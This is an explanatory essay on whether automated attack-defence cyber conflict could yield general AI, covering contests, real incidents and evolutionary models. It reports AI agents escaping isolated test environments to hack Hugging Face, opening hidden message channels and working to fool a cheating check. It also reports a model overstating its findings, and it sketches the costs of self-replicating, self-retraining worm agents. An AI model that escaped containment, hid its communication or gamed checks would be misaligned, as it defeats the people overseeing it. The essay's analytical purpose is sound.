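# Whether cyber conflict between automated systems could produce general AI

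## The claim and the premises it rests on

In cyber conflict between automated systems, the software attacking a computer system and the software defending it both choose their actions without a human deciding each step. One program probes a network for a way in, while another monitors the network, closes holes and removes intruders. When either program fails, a person or the software itself revises it and the contest resumes. Some people have suggested that such contests favour increasingly capable programs, and that enough rounds could produce general AI or make it arrive sooner. General AI here means a system that can do most intellectual tasks people do, including tasks that nobody specifically trained it for.

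Much of the idea's appeal comes from biology. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a 2026 press release from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry credits evolution with creating "the cognitive capabilities of the human mind". His co-author Luc Steels, an AI researcher, adds that AI development will tap the same power, probably soon. If competition among predators, prey and parasites could help produce such capabilities, perhaps competition between attacking and defending programs could too. The analogy needs much more checking, though, because many evolutionary arms races have led only to traits such as thicker shells and stronger venom.

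### Background

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the flaw. Malware is software that people use to attack, spy on or take over computers, and a worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders use patches to remove flaws and detection software to look for known malicious code or suspicious behaviour.

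An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Many current agents consist of a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text) and ordinary software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

Training a model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the model normally leaves them unchanged, so an agent can go through a thousand conflicts and be no better at the end unless what it learned is stored somewhere else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that modify themselves, distinguishes several places where a change can occur, including the model's parameters, a memory of accumulated experience, and the tools the agent creates and reuses. A worm that leaves its next copy a note about which passwords worked has changed its memory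 but not the model inside it.

Selection happens when some variants survive and leave more copies than others because of how they perform. It is blind when no person sets the criterion or controls which programs spread. People do both in controlled breeding, as when AI developers test several candidate models and keep the best. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "ecosystem" and "breeder" scenarios. Coevolution happens when two or more populations adapt to each other. Self-play is a version of this used in training, in which a system practises against copies of itself, earlier versions or opponents that are learning at the same time. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing millions of games against itself.

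### The four premises

No author seems to have set out the whole argument. The four premises below are a reconstruction from partial statements, often by people arguing for something else.

1. Automated attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.
2. The adaptation retains gains in capability and passes them on.
3. The capability gained is general.
4. General AI therefore comes sooner, or in another form, than it would have without the conflict.

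Most security professionals would recognise something like premise 1 from their own work. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) describes a cycle in which attackers exploit vulnerabilities, defenders contain the damage and patch, and each side learns to improve its methods in response to the other's. If both sides used AI agents, the defender could adapt by retraining its agents or by using agents that adapt while they run. However, people do much of the adapting in the familiar cycle, so it is only partial evidence that software could sustain one by itself.

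*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states premise 2 directly under the name "capability ratchet". On this view, agents almost never lose a capability, evolution selects for more capable variants, and nothing selects for less capable ones. The last claim seems too strong. A program with more functions uses more computing resources and has more that detection software can detect, so a leaner variant may spread further. Programs can also keep adapting forever without overall progress if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is called cycling. Changes can also be superficial. According to *Darwin inside the machines*, a 2008 conference paper, the malware of the time still evolved mostly by altering its appearance, and each new instance kept the exact core functionality of its ancestor. This was adaptation to detection software, but it produced no new capability to pass on.

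Most of the disagreement is probably about premise 3. A system can become more robust within a contest, meaning better at beating unfamiliar opponents in it, without getting better at contract law or planning an experiment. General AI would need a great deal of transfer, which is improvement on tasks of a different kind from those in training. One argument for transfer is that hacking is broad, since an intruder may have to read documentation, write code and fool an employee by email. But selection rewards whatever works, and simple methods often work. In a press release, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reached human level, citing the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts without anything like superior intelligence. The same example is also a reason to doubt that selection for successful attacks would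 make programs more general.

Premise 4 is a comparison, which is easy to overlook. Large companies are trying to build general AI anyway, so the conflict only matters for this question if it changes when general AI arrives or what kind of system it is. For example, the system might develop outside any laboratory, or its training might reward concealment. The conflict could also delay general AI, if a bad enough attack led governments to restrict AI development.

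The argument needs all four of its premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). One version of the claim needs only three of the premises, and would get about 34% on the same assumptions.

### Three versions of the claim

In the blind-selection version of the claim, a worm might carry an agent that rewrites parts of its own code whenever it copies itself. Copies that evade detection would spread, and the others would die out. This version depends on all four premises in their most demanding form, because no person saves the good variants or points the population towards broader skills.

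The claim also requires systems that can replicate themselves completely. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* states that natural selection acts on any replicating system in which heritable variants can arise that differ in their potential to replicate. The essay recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. It objects that this cannot happen until computers copy themselves completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it.

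Selection without a human judge works at a small scale. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), each program, starting from a single ancestor, made two mutated copies of itself, and new copies overwrote old ones once a fixed amount of storage was full. Nobody scored the programs. Over the lifespan of 500 of them, the average time to replicate fell to 41 seconds, 23% of the initial time. This is decent evidence that competition for space can retain improvements, but it gives no support to premise 3, because the improvement was in copying speed, which the set-up rewarded. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recasts Atari games and robot tasks as matters of life and death, and reports complex behaviour without any reward signal. But people still chose the environments, and skill at an Atari game is far from general ability.

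Blind selection might at least be faster among AI agents than among organisms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three mechanisms in a mathematical model. Natural selection alone can be extremely slow when the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Adaptation speeds up when descendants inherit what their predecessors learned, and speeds up again when the systems generate and select their own variants, if learning is effective enough. That condition matters because agents that can usefully redesign themselves are already quite capable, and some of that capability would have had to come from their developers.

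In the second version, a developer puts an attacking agent and a defending agent into a cyber range (a simulated network in which people test attack and defence skills) and updates the parameters of both after every bout. Meeting premises 1 and 2 is then mostly an engineering problem, because the developer can schedule rematches, store the improved parameters and bring in different opponents if the agents keep repeating the same strategies. The claim depends mainly on whether the skill transfers beyond the range. It also depends, to a lesser extent, on premise 4, since using the same computing power to train the model on mathematics or ordinary programming might have improved it more.

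The third version depends on people's decisions. For example, an intelligence service loses a network to a rival's agent, and its government responds by paying for a larger general-purpose model. The agents need not learn anything from fighting each other, so this version does not need premise 3. Any generality comes from the way developers already build general models. This version still needs premises 1 and 2 in a loose form, in which organisations respond to each other and keep the money, staff and models they have accumulated. Decision-makers must also believe, rightly or wrongly, that more general AI wins cyber conflicts, and their spending must bring general AI closer than it would otherwise have been.

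*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race of roughly this sort. Attacker and defender capabilities grow over time as AI models improve and as each side invests, so better AI is partly an input to the race. For rivalry to hasten general AI, the race must also speed up the development of AI models.

### Who has argued what

Ebrahim's *Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Peace*, a chapter in a 2022 book from Cambridge University Press, comes closest in wording to "cyber conflict leads to general AI". It warns that the speed, scale, automation and anonymity of AI could promote "an arms race toward cyber singularity". Cyber singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), surpasses human intelligence and can no longer be controlled or reversed, which is a higher bar than general AI as defined above.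 The chapter is about rivalry between nations, with companies also taking part, and not about selection among programs. Ebrahim's remedy is a global AI service corps that would direct talent towards cooperation. Ebrahim expects advances in sensory perception and natural language understanding to help turn AI into AGI, but hacking contests produce neither. *Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Peace* also concedes that the potential for AGI is "speculative" and the idea of cyber singularity "fuzzy", because nobody knows which technologies it would take.

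Ebrahim took the term from earlier work by Ishaani Priyadarshini and Chase Cotton, where it has a milder meaning. In *Exploring the Differences Between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Priyadarshini (2021) uses it for the appearance of bots in cyberspace that behave like humans or in more advanced ways. One of the main examples is bots that get past captchas, the tests websites use to tell people from programs. Priyadarshini argues that a type of singularity already exists by this standard. Captchas and the bots that defeat them are in a modest arms race, but getting past a captcha falls far short of general AI.

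*Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, a forum post with "Pre-AGI" in its title, describes a dangerous system that would come before general AI. The hypothetical Hacker-AI can find or create vulnerabilities and get around access controls, steal cryptographic keys without leaving traces, hide from all detection methods, and prevent its removal from a device. None of this assumes AGI. The push to build it comes from people and organisations that want hacking to take less labour, and from rival nations that might see being first as a matter of survival. The post predicts fights between Hacker-AIs with different owners, which resembles the start of the blind-selection story, but it also suggests that the first Hacker-AI would fight off latecomers and might remain the only one. If one program wins permanently, the mutual adaptation stops, and premise 1 fails.

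Under the post, a commenter and the author disagreed about premise 3. The commenter doubted that even a very strong narrow system could hide from so many different devices and detection set-ups, and found the threat model convincing only for a fully general agent. The author replied that reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code) is "a finite game" with a known goal, so one can define rules and train an AI on it. If the author is right, narrow systems can win and the conflict creates little pressure towards generality. If the commenter is right, perfect concealment takes general ability, though most attackers can profit from concealment that is far from perfect.

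Other evolutionary arguments about AI are more developed than this, but most have a different conclusion. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary, and that pressure among corporations and militaries will favour agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He treats intelligence beyond the human level as a hypothetical. His argument is about the character that competition gives AI systems, so it bears more on the "in another form" half of premise 4 than on whether general AI arrives.

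The dispute over *Evolvable AI* is similar. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, replying in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees with his opponents that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. They disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and without authorisation by exploiting vulnerabilities in host machines. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", although it opens the way to it. So even those most worried about blind selection do not claim that it has started. It may also be hard to tell when it does. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a deployed system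 has become evolvable enough to need controls.

*Adaptive agentic worms are here*, published on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to stating the blind-selection version explicitly. It says that if hacking agents that spread by themselves could also learn continuously, "self-replication, selection pressure, and heritable variation" would all operate on a population of software agents. This is roughly premises 1 and 2, conditional on a breakthrough in continuous learning. The passage offers no argument for premise 3, the step from there to general AI.

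## How far attack and defence are already automated

The first premise, that automated attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, is probably the easiest of the four to check, because people have been automating both jobs for decades. Worms spread by themselves in the 1980s, and ordinary commercial security products now quarantine files and disconnect machines from a network without human approval. But most of this software follows fixed rules. A case supports premise 1 only if the attacker and defender are both automated and each changes in response to the other without human intervention. The table summarizes the main cases.

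| Case | Was the attacker automated? | Was the defender automated? | Did either adapt without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held in 2016 | Yes | Yes | A little, within one day |
| AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in 2025 | There was no attacker | Yes | No |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges, a research experiment | Yes | Yes | Possibly, within a test |
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign reported in 2025 | Mostly | Unknown | Unknown |
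| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Detection only | The attacker did |
| UK government test networks, 2026 | Yes | There was no defender | No |

### Contests between machines

The closest match to premise 1 is the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in August 2016 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams each entered a computer that had to play without human help. All seven computers ran the same set of new programs, which contained vulnerabilities. Over nearly a hundred short rounds, each computer could patch its own copies of the programs, filter its network traffic, and submit exploits against the other six.

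DARPA scored each program by multiplying three numbers, which measured whether the program still worked at a reasonable speed, whether the machine had avoided exploitation, and how many opponents the machine had exploited. A machine whose patch broke a program therefore scored nothing for that program, even if its attacks on it had succeeded. Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round, so patching was sometimes a mistake.

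The rules let each machine inspect its opponents' patched programs, so it could look for flaws in a patch or copy a good one. The machines could therefore adapt to each other without people, on a small scale. However, the programs ran on an operating system that DARPA had stripped down for the contest, and the machines' developers had written their basic methods in advance. A machine could change its move in response to the previous round, but it couldn't invent a new way of finding vulnerabilities.

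The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure. It then played 14 human teams in the hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference, and finished last. That contest used the same simplified operating system, so the conditions suited Mayhem about as well as any could. In 2016, then, people could automate both attack and defence, but only well below the level of skilled humans.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Automated systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, and DARPA encouraged teams to use large language models. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, the seven finalists found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. The essay calls them new, but DARPA had planted them. By DARPA's count, the systems patched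 43 of them and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. This is much better evidence of useful automatic defence than the 2016 contest. But the teams didn't attack each other, and the software they searched didn't change in response to them, so the contest isn't evidence of mutual adaptation.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes an experiment in which the attacker faces an active opponent. The researchers first ran a language-model agent as the attacker through three tiers of increasingly realistic test networks, and found that networks with a fixed design were offering less and less resistance. They then added language-model agents as defenders, which significantly reduced the attacker's success rate. Of the contests here, this one most resembles the set-up in premise 1. But a fall in the attacker's success is only half of one cycle. For the premise to hold, the attacker would have to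 recover by finding something new, and the defender would then have to respond.

### Attacks on real organisations

Attackers outside the laboratory have automated a lot of their work. Schneier, Adkins and Evron report that in July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to produce commands for reconnaissance and data theft as it ran. They also report that Anthropic caught a criminal using its model Claude to break into networks, decide which data to steal, and work out how much money to demand.

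In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger case, in which a group it called GTG-1002, and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude for espionage against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published little technical evidence that would let anyone else verify the 80–90% estimate.

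Anthropic's account covers the attacker in far more detail than the defences of the organisations under attack, so it gives little evidence about whether any automated defender was involved. The campaign ended when Anthropic's staff noticed the misuse and banned the accounts. Someone at a company that rents out a model can suddenly cut off an attacker's access. That is a fairly serious obstacle to a contest that continues without people, though it doesn't affect attackers who run a freely downloadable model.

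The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went much further. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could hack. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them as agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get a better score.

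*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), in the magazine Fortune, reported that most of these actions failed, but the agents quickly replaced each failed approach with another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrative access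 across several clusters of machines. Nobody was directing them, and OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

So the attacker was automated by any reasonable standard, but the defender was only partly automated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted through the company's security data and that the resulting pattern of signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Afterwards, AI agents went through the attackers' log and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and the company later made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that waiting for people had hurt its defence.

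The first models Hugging Face tried for the log analysis, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face presents this as a reason for defenders to have such a model ready, not as an argument against safety filters. I expect this problem to shrink as AI companies verify security teams in advance, but it put the defender at a disadvantage here.

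The best evidence about adaptation comes from inside OpenAI, shortly before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders shut down an internal server after finding that agents had taken control of it, and over that day and the next they closed the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and from 8 July the agents found a different flaw and a different way to leave each other messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs during this period and failed to act on them.

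This exchange consisted of one move by the human defenders and one reply by the agents. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the earlier message channel was open, and that training had rewarded improvised communication of this kind. The agents that found the second channel may therefore have owed some of their skill to a training process that people ran. On 19 July, agents using yet another model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This is a small example of one group of agents benefiting from another group's work without a person passing it on. People at OpenAI then ended the contest by stopping the tests and locking away the research model. Later in the summer, the company paused some of its other training.

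METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool this check. It was their most elaborate adaptation, yet as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Agents can evidently adapt to an opponent without being told to, but without feedback from a real one they can also waste a great deal of effort. METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so some of the details may be wrong.

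### Test networks with nobody defending them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

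Completion rates rose quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, but the first completions of Cooling Tower are harder to dismiss that way.

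For premise 1, though, the lack of defenders in these tests matters more than the scores. AISI says its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same about the GPT-5.5 tests, and the ranges still lacked these features when AISI described them in July. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response, partly because undefended ranges are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

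AISI added that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into a real company's network despite its monitoring and security staff, but that attack involved different agents and only one target.

Some writers think the two-sided version has already arrived, or nearly. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, states in its abstract that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems "is not a current capability", but also claims there that opposing AI agents can already "learn, escalate, and counter each other dynamically". Much of the paper's technical evidence comes from security vendors and trade websites, so it can't settle the matter. The first statement fits the cases above better. Automated attackers can now run for days by themselves, and automated defenders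 exist too, but in the real attacks people made the important decisions.

### Whether defenders will hand over control

Premise 1 could still come true later, if defenders let software make those decisions. Schneier, Adkins and Evron expect AI-assisted defence to develop in four overlapping phases, which they label as speculation:

1. AI tools make it much easier to find vulnerabilities, so that more people can do it and experts have time for harder problems.
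2. Companies turn these tools into a routine operation, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
3. Software developers build the search into their production process, so that AI finds and patches flaws before the software reaches any customer.
4. Organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they already run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor. The essay calls this the self-healing network.

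The first phase has begun. AISI spent two weeks using a range of leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. The models helped it find several, including a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's engineers then fixed them. In terms of premise 1, only the search was automated, and only in part.

Premise 1 needs a defence that changes in response to attacks without waiting for a person, and only the fourth phase would provide one. That phase also has the most obvious problems. A patch can break the program it repairs, it may be incompatible with the vendor's next update, and it isn't clear who is liable if something goes wrong. Wilson and Donnelly add that an automatic defender might overreact to harmless events, or that an attacker might manipulate it into doing damage. An overreaction could do the same harm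 as an attack, for example by shutting down a hospital's network.

Attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders. If an attacking agent fails in 9,900 of 10,000 attempts, its owner may not care, but a defending agent that is wrong 1% of the time could be unusable. Attack will therefore probably stay more automated than defence for some time. But if attackers need 13 hours to take over a network and people need a weekend to respond, defenders will be under heavy pressure to accept some mistakes. They'll probably first automate actions that are easy to undo, such as isolating a machine, and keep people in charge of changes to important software for longer.

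### Whether the contest would last

Even if both sides become automated, the contest would have to last a long time to produce much, and it would end if either side won permanently.

Researchers usually discuss this as the offence-defence balance, a term that originally meant whether military technology makes attacking or defending easier, and so how tempting it is to start a war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender. Attackers need only one success, and they choose the target, the time and the goal, while defence has to be reliable and involves more bureaucracy. But defenders design the network, can watch everything that happens on it and can recover from damage, and an attacker may have to get through every layer of protection. Lohn concludes that the subject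 has too many sides for a single answer, and that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He calls his individual assessments preliminary.

Premise 1 doesn't depend much on who is ahead. If either side wins 80% of the time, the other has every reason to keep changing. The contest would end if one side's advantage became so large that the losing side gave up or the winning side no longer needed to improve. Lohn also considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. Several count against such an ending, including that superiority is fleeting, that capabilities don't last, and that a successful defence doesn't discourage attackers. But these propositions describe conflict between people. Attackers may persist only because attacks are cheap, and this could change.

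The contest would most plausibly fade if defenders fixed flaws faster than developers created them. As a simple model, suppose that developers add *n* exploitable flaws a month to the software in use, and that defenders repair a fraction *f* of the outstanding flaws each month. The total settles at *n*/*f*, where repairs equal additions. With 100 new flaws a month and 10% repaired, there would be 1,000 flaws at any time. If automatic patching raised the repaired share to 50%, there would be 200. Faster repair shrinks the total, but only a fall in *n* could bring it to zero, and *n* could just as well rise if companies use AI to write much more code without checking it properly.

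Formally verified software is the most direct way to reduce *n*. It comes with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of flaws. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) whose developers completed such a proof in 2009. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, so verifying it the same way would take an impossible amount of labour. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that labour, which seems like the best reason to think defence could eventually win.

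Even then, a proof covers only what the specification mentions. Some of the most useful things the agents found while breaking into Hugging Face were credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and no proof about the software would have protected those. People would also keep using old, unverified systems for decades, as they do now. So defenders could win in well-run organisations while attacks elsewhere still often succeeded.

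It's less clear how this would affect the pressure to adapt. At first, fewer flaws might increase the pressure on attackers, because only more capable programs would find the ones that remain. But once a well-protected bank costs more to break into than it's worth, a criminal can go after a dentist's office with ten-year-old software, or send its receptionist a convincing email. Governments that want a particular secret would still have reason to build better attackers, but also to supervise them closely. A partial win for defence would therefore leave plenty of cyber conflict, most of it against weak targets where old methods still work.

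## Whether attacking and defending programs evolve

Attackers and defenders could fight for decades without getting any closer to general AI if each round's improvements disappeared before the next. Premise 2 is that the adaptation retains gains in capability and passes them on. Natural selection does this among organisms without anyone planning it. Whether it could do the same among programs depends mostly on what a program copies when it copies itself.

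### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. Members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit those differences. These conditions don't require genes, so programs can meet them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that populations can be more or less Darwinian. The clearest cases have plenty of variation, copying that is accurate but not perfect, and small changes that usually have small effects.

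Ordinary self-copying malware lacks the variation that evolution needs. A worm copies its files exactly, and the rare copying error is much more likely to crash the program than to improve it. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat most computer viruses as a marginal case, in which some programs leave more copies than others but no new variants arise. Some malware does vary, by encrypting or rearranging its code each time it copies itself. But if every copy generates a new disguise at random, a copy that gets past a virus scanner doesn't pass its disguise on to its own copies.

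A laboratory's models easily meet all three conditions. Developers train several versions, keep the ones that do best on tests, and reuse their parameters, data or training methods in the next model. But the process is not much like evolution in bacteria. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow ideas from each other, so useful changes can spread without descent, and that a new model can differ from the old one in large, planned ways. OpenAI did not develop GPT-5 because GPT-4 had left more copies of itself than its rivals. The process is controlled breeding, and cyber conflict changes such a model only if its developers let the results influence the training.

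An agent that calls a model hosted on a company's servers is a harder case, because it can copy and rewrite only a small part of what makes it work.

### Ten thousand copies of a script

Suppose an attacker releases an agent that multiplies to 10,000 copies. Each copy is a 50-kilobyte script, roughly the length of a long magazine article, containing instructions, a few tools and notes on which passwords have worked. For each decision, the script sends a description of the situation to a hosted language model and carries out the reply. All 10,000 scripts call the same model. When a script copies itself, it uses the model to generate a slightly altered version, so there is plenty of variation. Defenders delete some of the copies, and the survivors replace them by copying themselves.

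Suppose one script gains a change that gives it 10% more offspring per generation than the others. A lone variant usually dies out by chance even with that advantage. But if it gets established, its numbers relative to the rest grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and it makes up half the population after about 97 generations (1.1⁹⁷ ≈ 10,000), or four days at one generation an hour. Selection could therefore improve the scripts quickly, for example by favouring a better order of attack or a way to set off fewer alarms.

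The model stays the same from one generation of scripts to the next because no script has its own copy of the parameters to alter or pass on. The model changes only if the company replaces it, and a replacement reaches all the scripts at once. The company could also stop the whole population within an afternoon by closing the account.

Most of the agent's competence is in the model, which has learned programming languages, network protocols and English. The script needs to contain almost none of this. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would be 20 million times the size of a 50-kilobyte script. Size is a crude measure of competence, but it gives some idea of how little of the agent is open to selection.

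Selection could get around this in one way, by favouring scripts that switch to a better model, because the script includes the name of the model it calls. The population would keep that improvement, but the improvement would depend on a developer having already built the better model, probably for other reasons.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment along these lines, with arithmetic instead of hacking. Twenty agents used the same hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent had to work out the same sum with five-digit numbers. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt the model had rewritten from a profitable agent's. The agents didn't know the market's rules and received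 no feedback. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds.

The gain is large, and the population retained it. But the model could already do the arithmetic when told to work step by step, and selection favored prompts that told it to. Some of the gain may not be due to selection. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This may be because the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, but with only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance.

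A second market charged for the length of the model's output and ignored mistakes. Accuracy in that market fell from 37% to 10%, and successful prompts told the model to be "a silent calculator" and show no working. This is fairly direct evidence against a "capability ratchet", the idea that evolving agents almost never lose a capability. Attacking agents would face similar costs if they paid for their model by the word. If simple attacks on weak targets brought in enough money, selection could favour agents that reason less.

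Selection can also reward variety instead of skill. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models a lineage whose members each pick one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. Suppose that malware can spread using stolen passwords in 70% of generations and a software flaw in the other 30%. A lineage that always uses passwords dies out the first time they fail. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 70% of its members use passwords and 30% use the flaw. Compared with that lineage, one that splits its members equally loses 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08 in log growth per generation, or about 8% of its relative size. So a population could become better adapted by changing the mix of methods it already has, without gaining any new capability.

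Evolution in the scripts could still do serious harm that tests of the model alone would miss. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess the surrounding agentic system as well as the model, which seems right for a case like this one. But on this set-up the conflict can't build a more general model, however harmful the scripts become.

### Agents that carry their own model

An agent could avoid these limits by carrying an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Each copy of the agent could then retrain its model on its own successes and failures and pass the new parameters to its offspring. Selection would act on the model, which holds most of the agent's competence.

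The improvements also wouldn't have to come from random mutation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which AI systems design their own descendants.

A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes, over a million times the size of the script. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about eight minutes. Retraining all the parameters by standard methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 480 gigabytes in total, which requires a server with about eight data-centre chips.

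A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of attack records, that is 6 × 30 billion × 100 million, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, eight chips would finish in about an hour and a half, which a criminal group could afford. Training 10,000 copies would take about 125,000 chip-hours per generation, or $250,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, before counting the cost of carrying out the attacks.

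A state could supply the computing resources needed to retrain such a model, but a worm would have to steal them. Most office computers couldn't do the retraining, so the worm's copies would have to run mainly in data centres, where owners tend to notice unauthorised use of their most expensive chips. Using smaller models, or training only a small add-on to the parameters, would considerably reduce the resources needed.

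Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 150,000 times as much computation as the update, or about 27 years on those eight chips. This suggests that most of an agent's breadth of ability would come from whoever trained the original model. It doesn't limit hacking ability, because an update can greatly improve a particular skill with far less computation than the original training.

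Each copy would also need a way to tell whether retraining had improved it. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 55% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,600 attempts by each version. Blind selection makes the comparison automatically, since worse versions leave fewer copies, but every attempt on a real network may alert a defender. An agent that tests its own variants could be more careful, provided its test is good. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, generating more variants against a mistaken target only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's agents made this kind of mistake in July, when they spent days trying to fool a check that apparently didn't exist.

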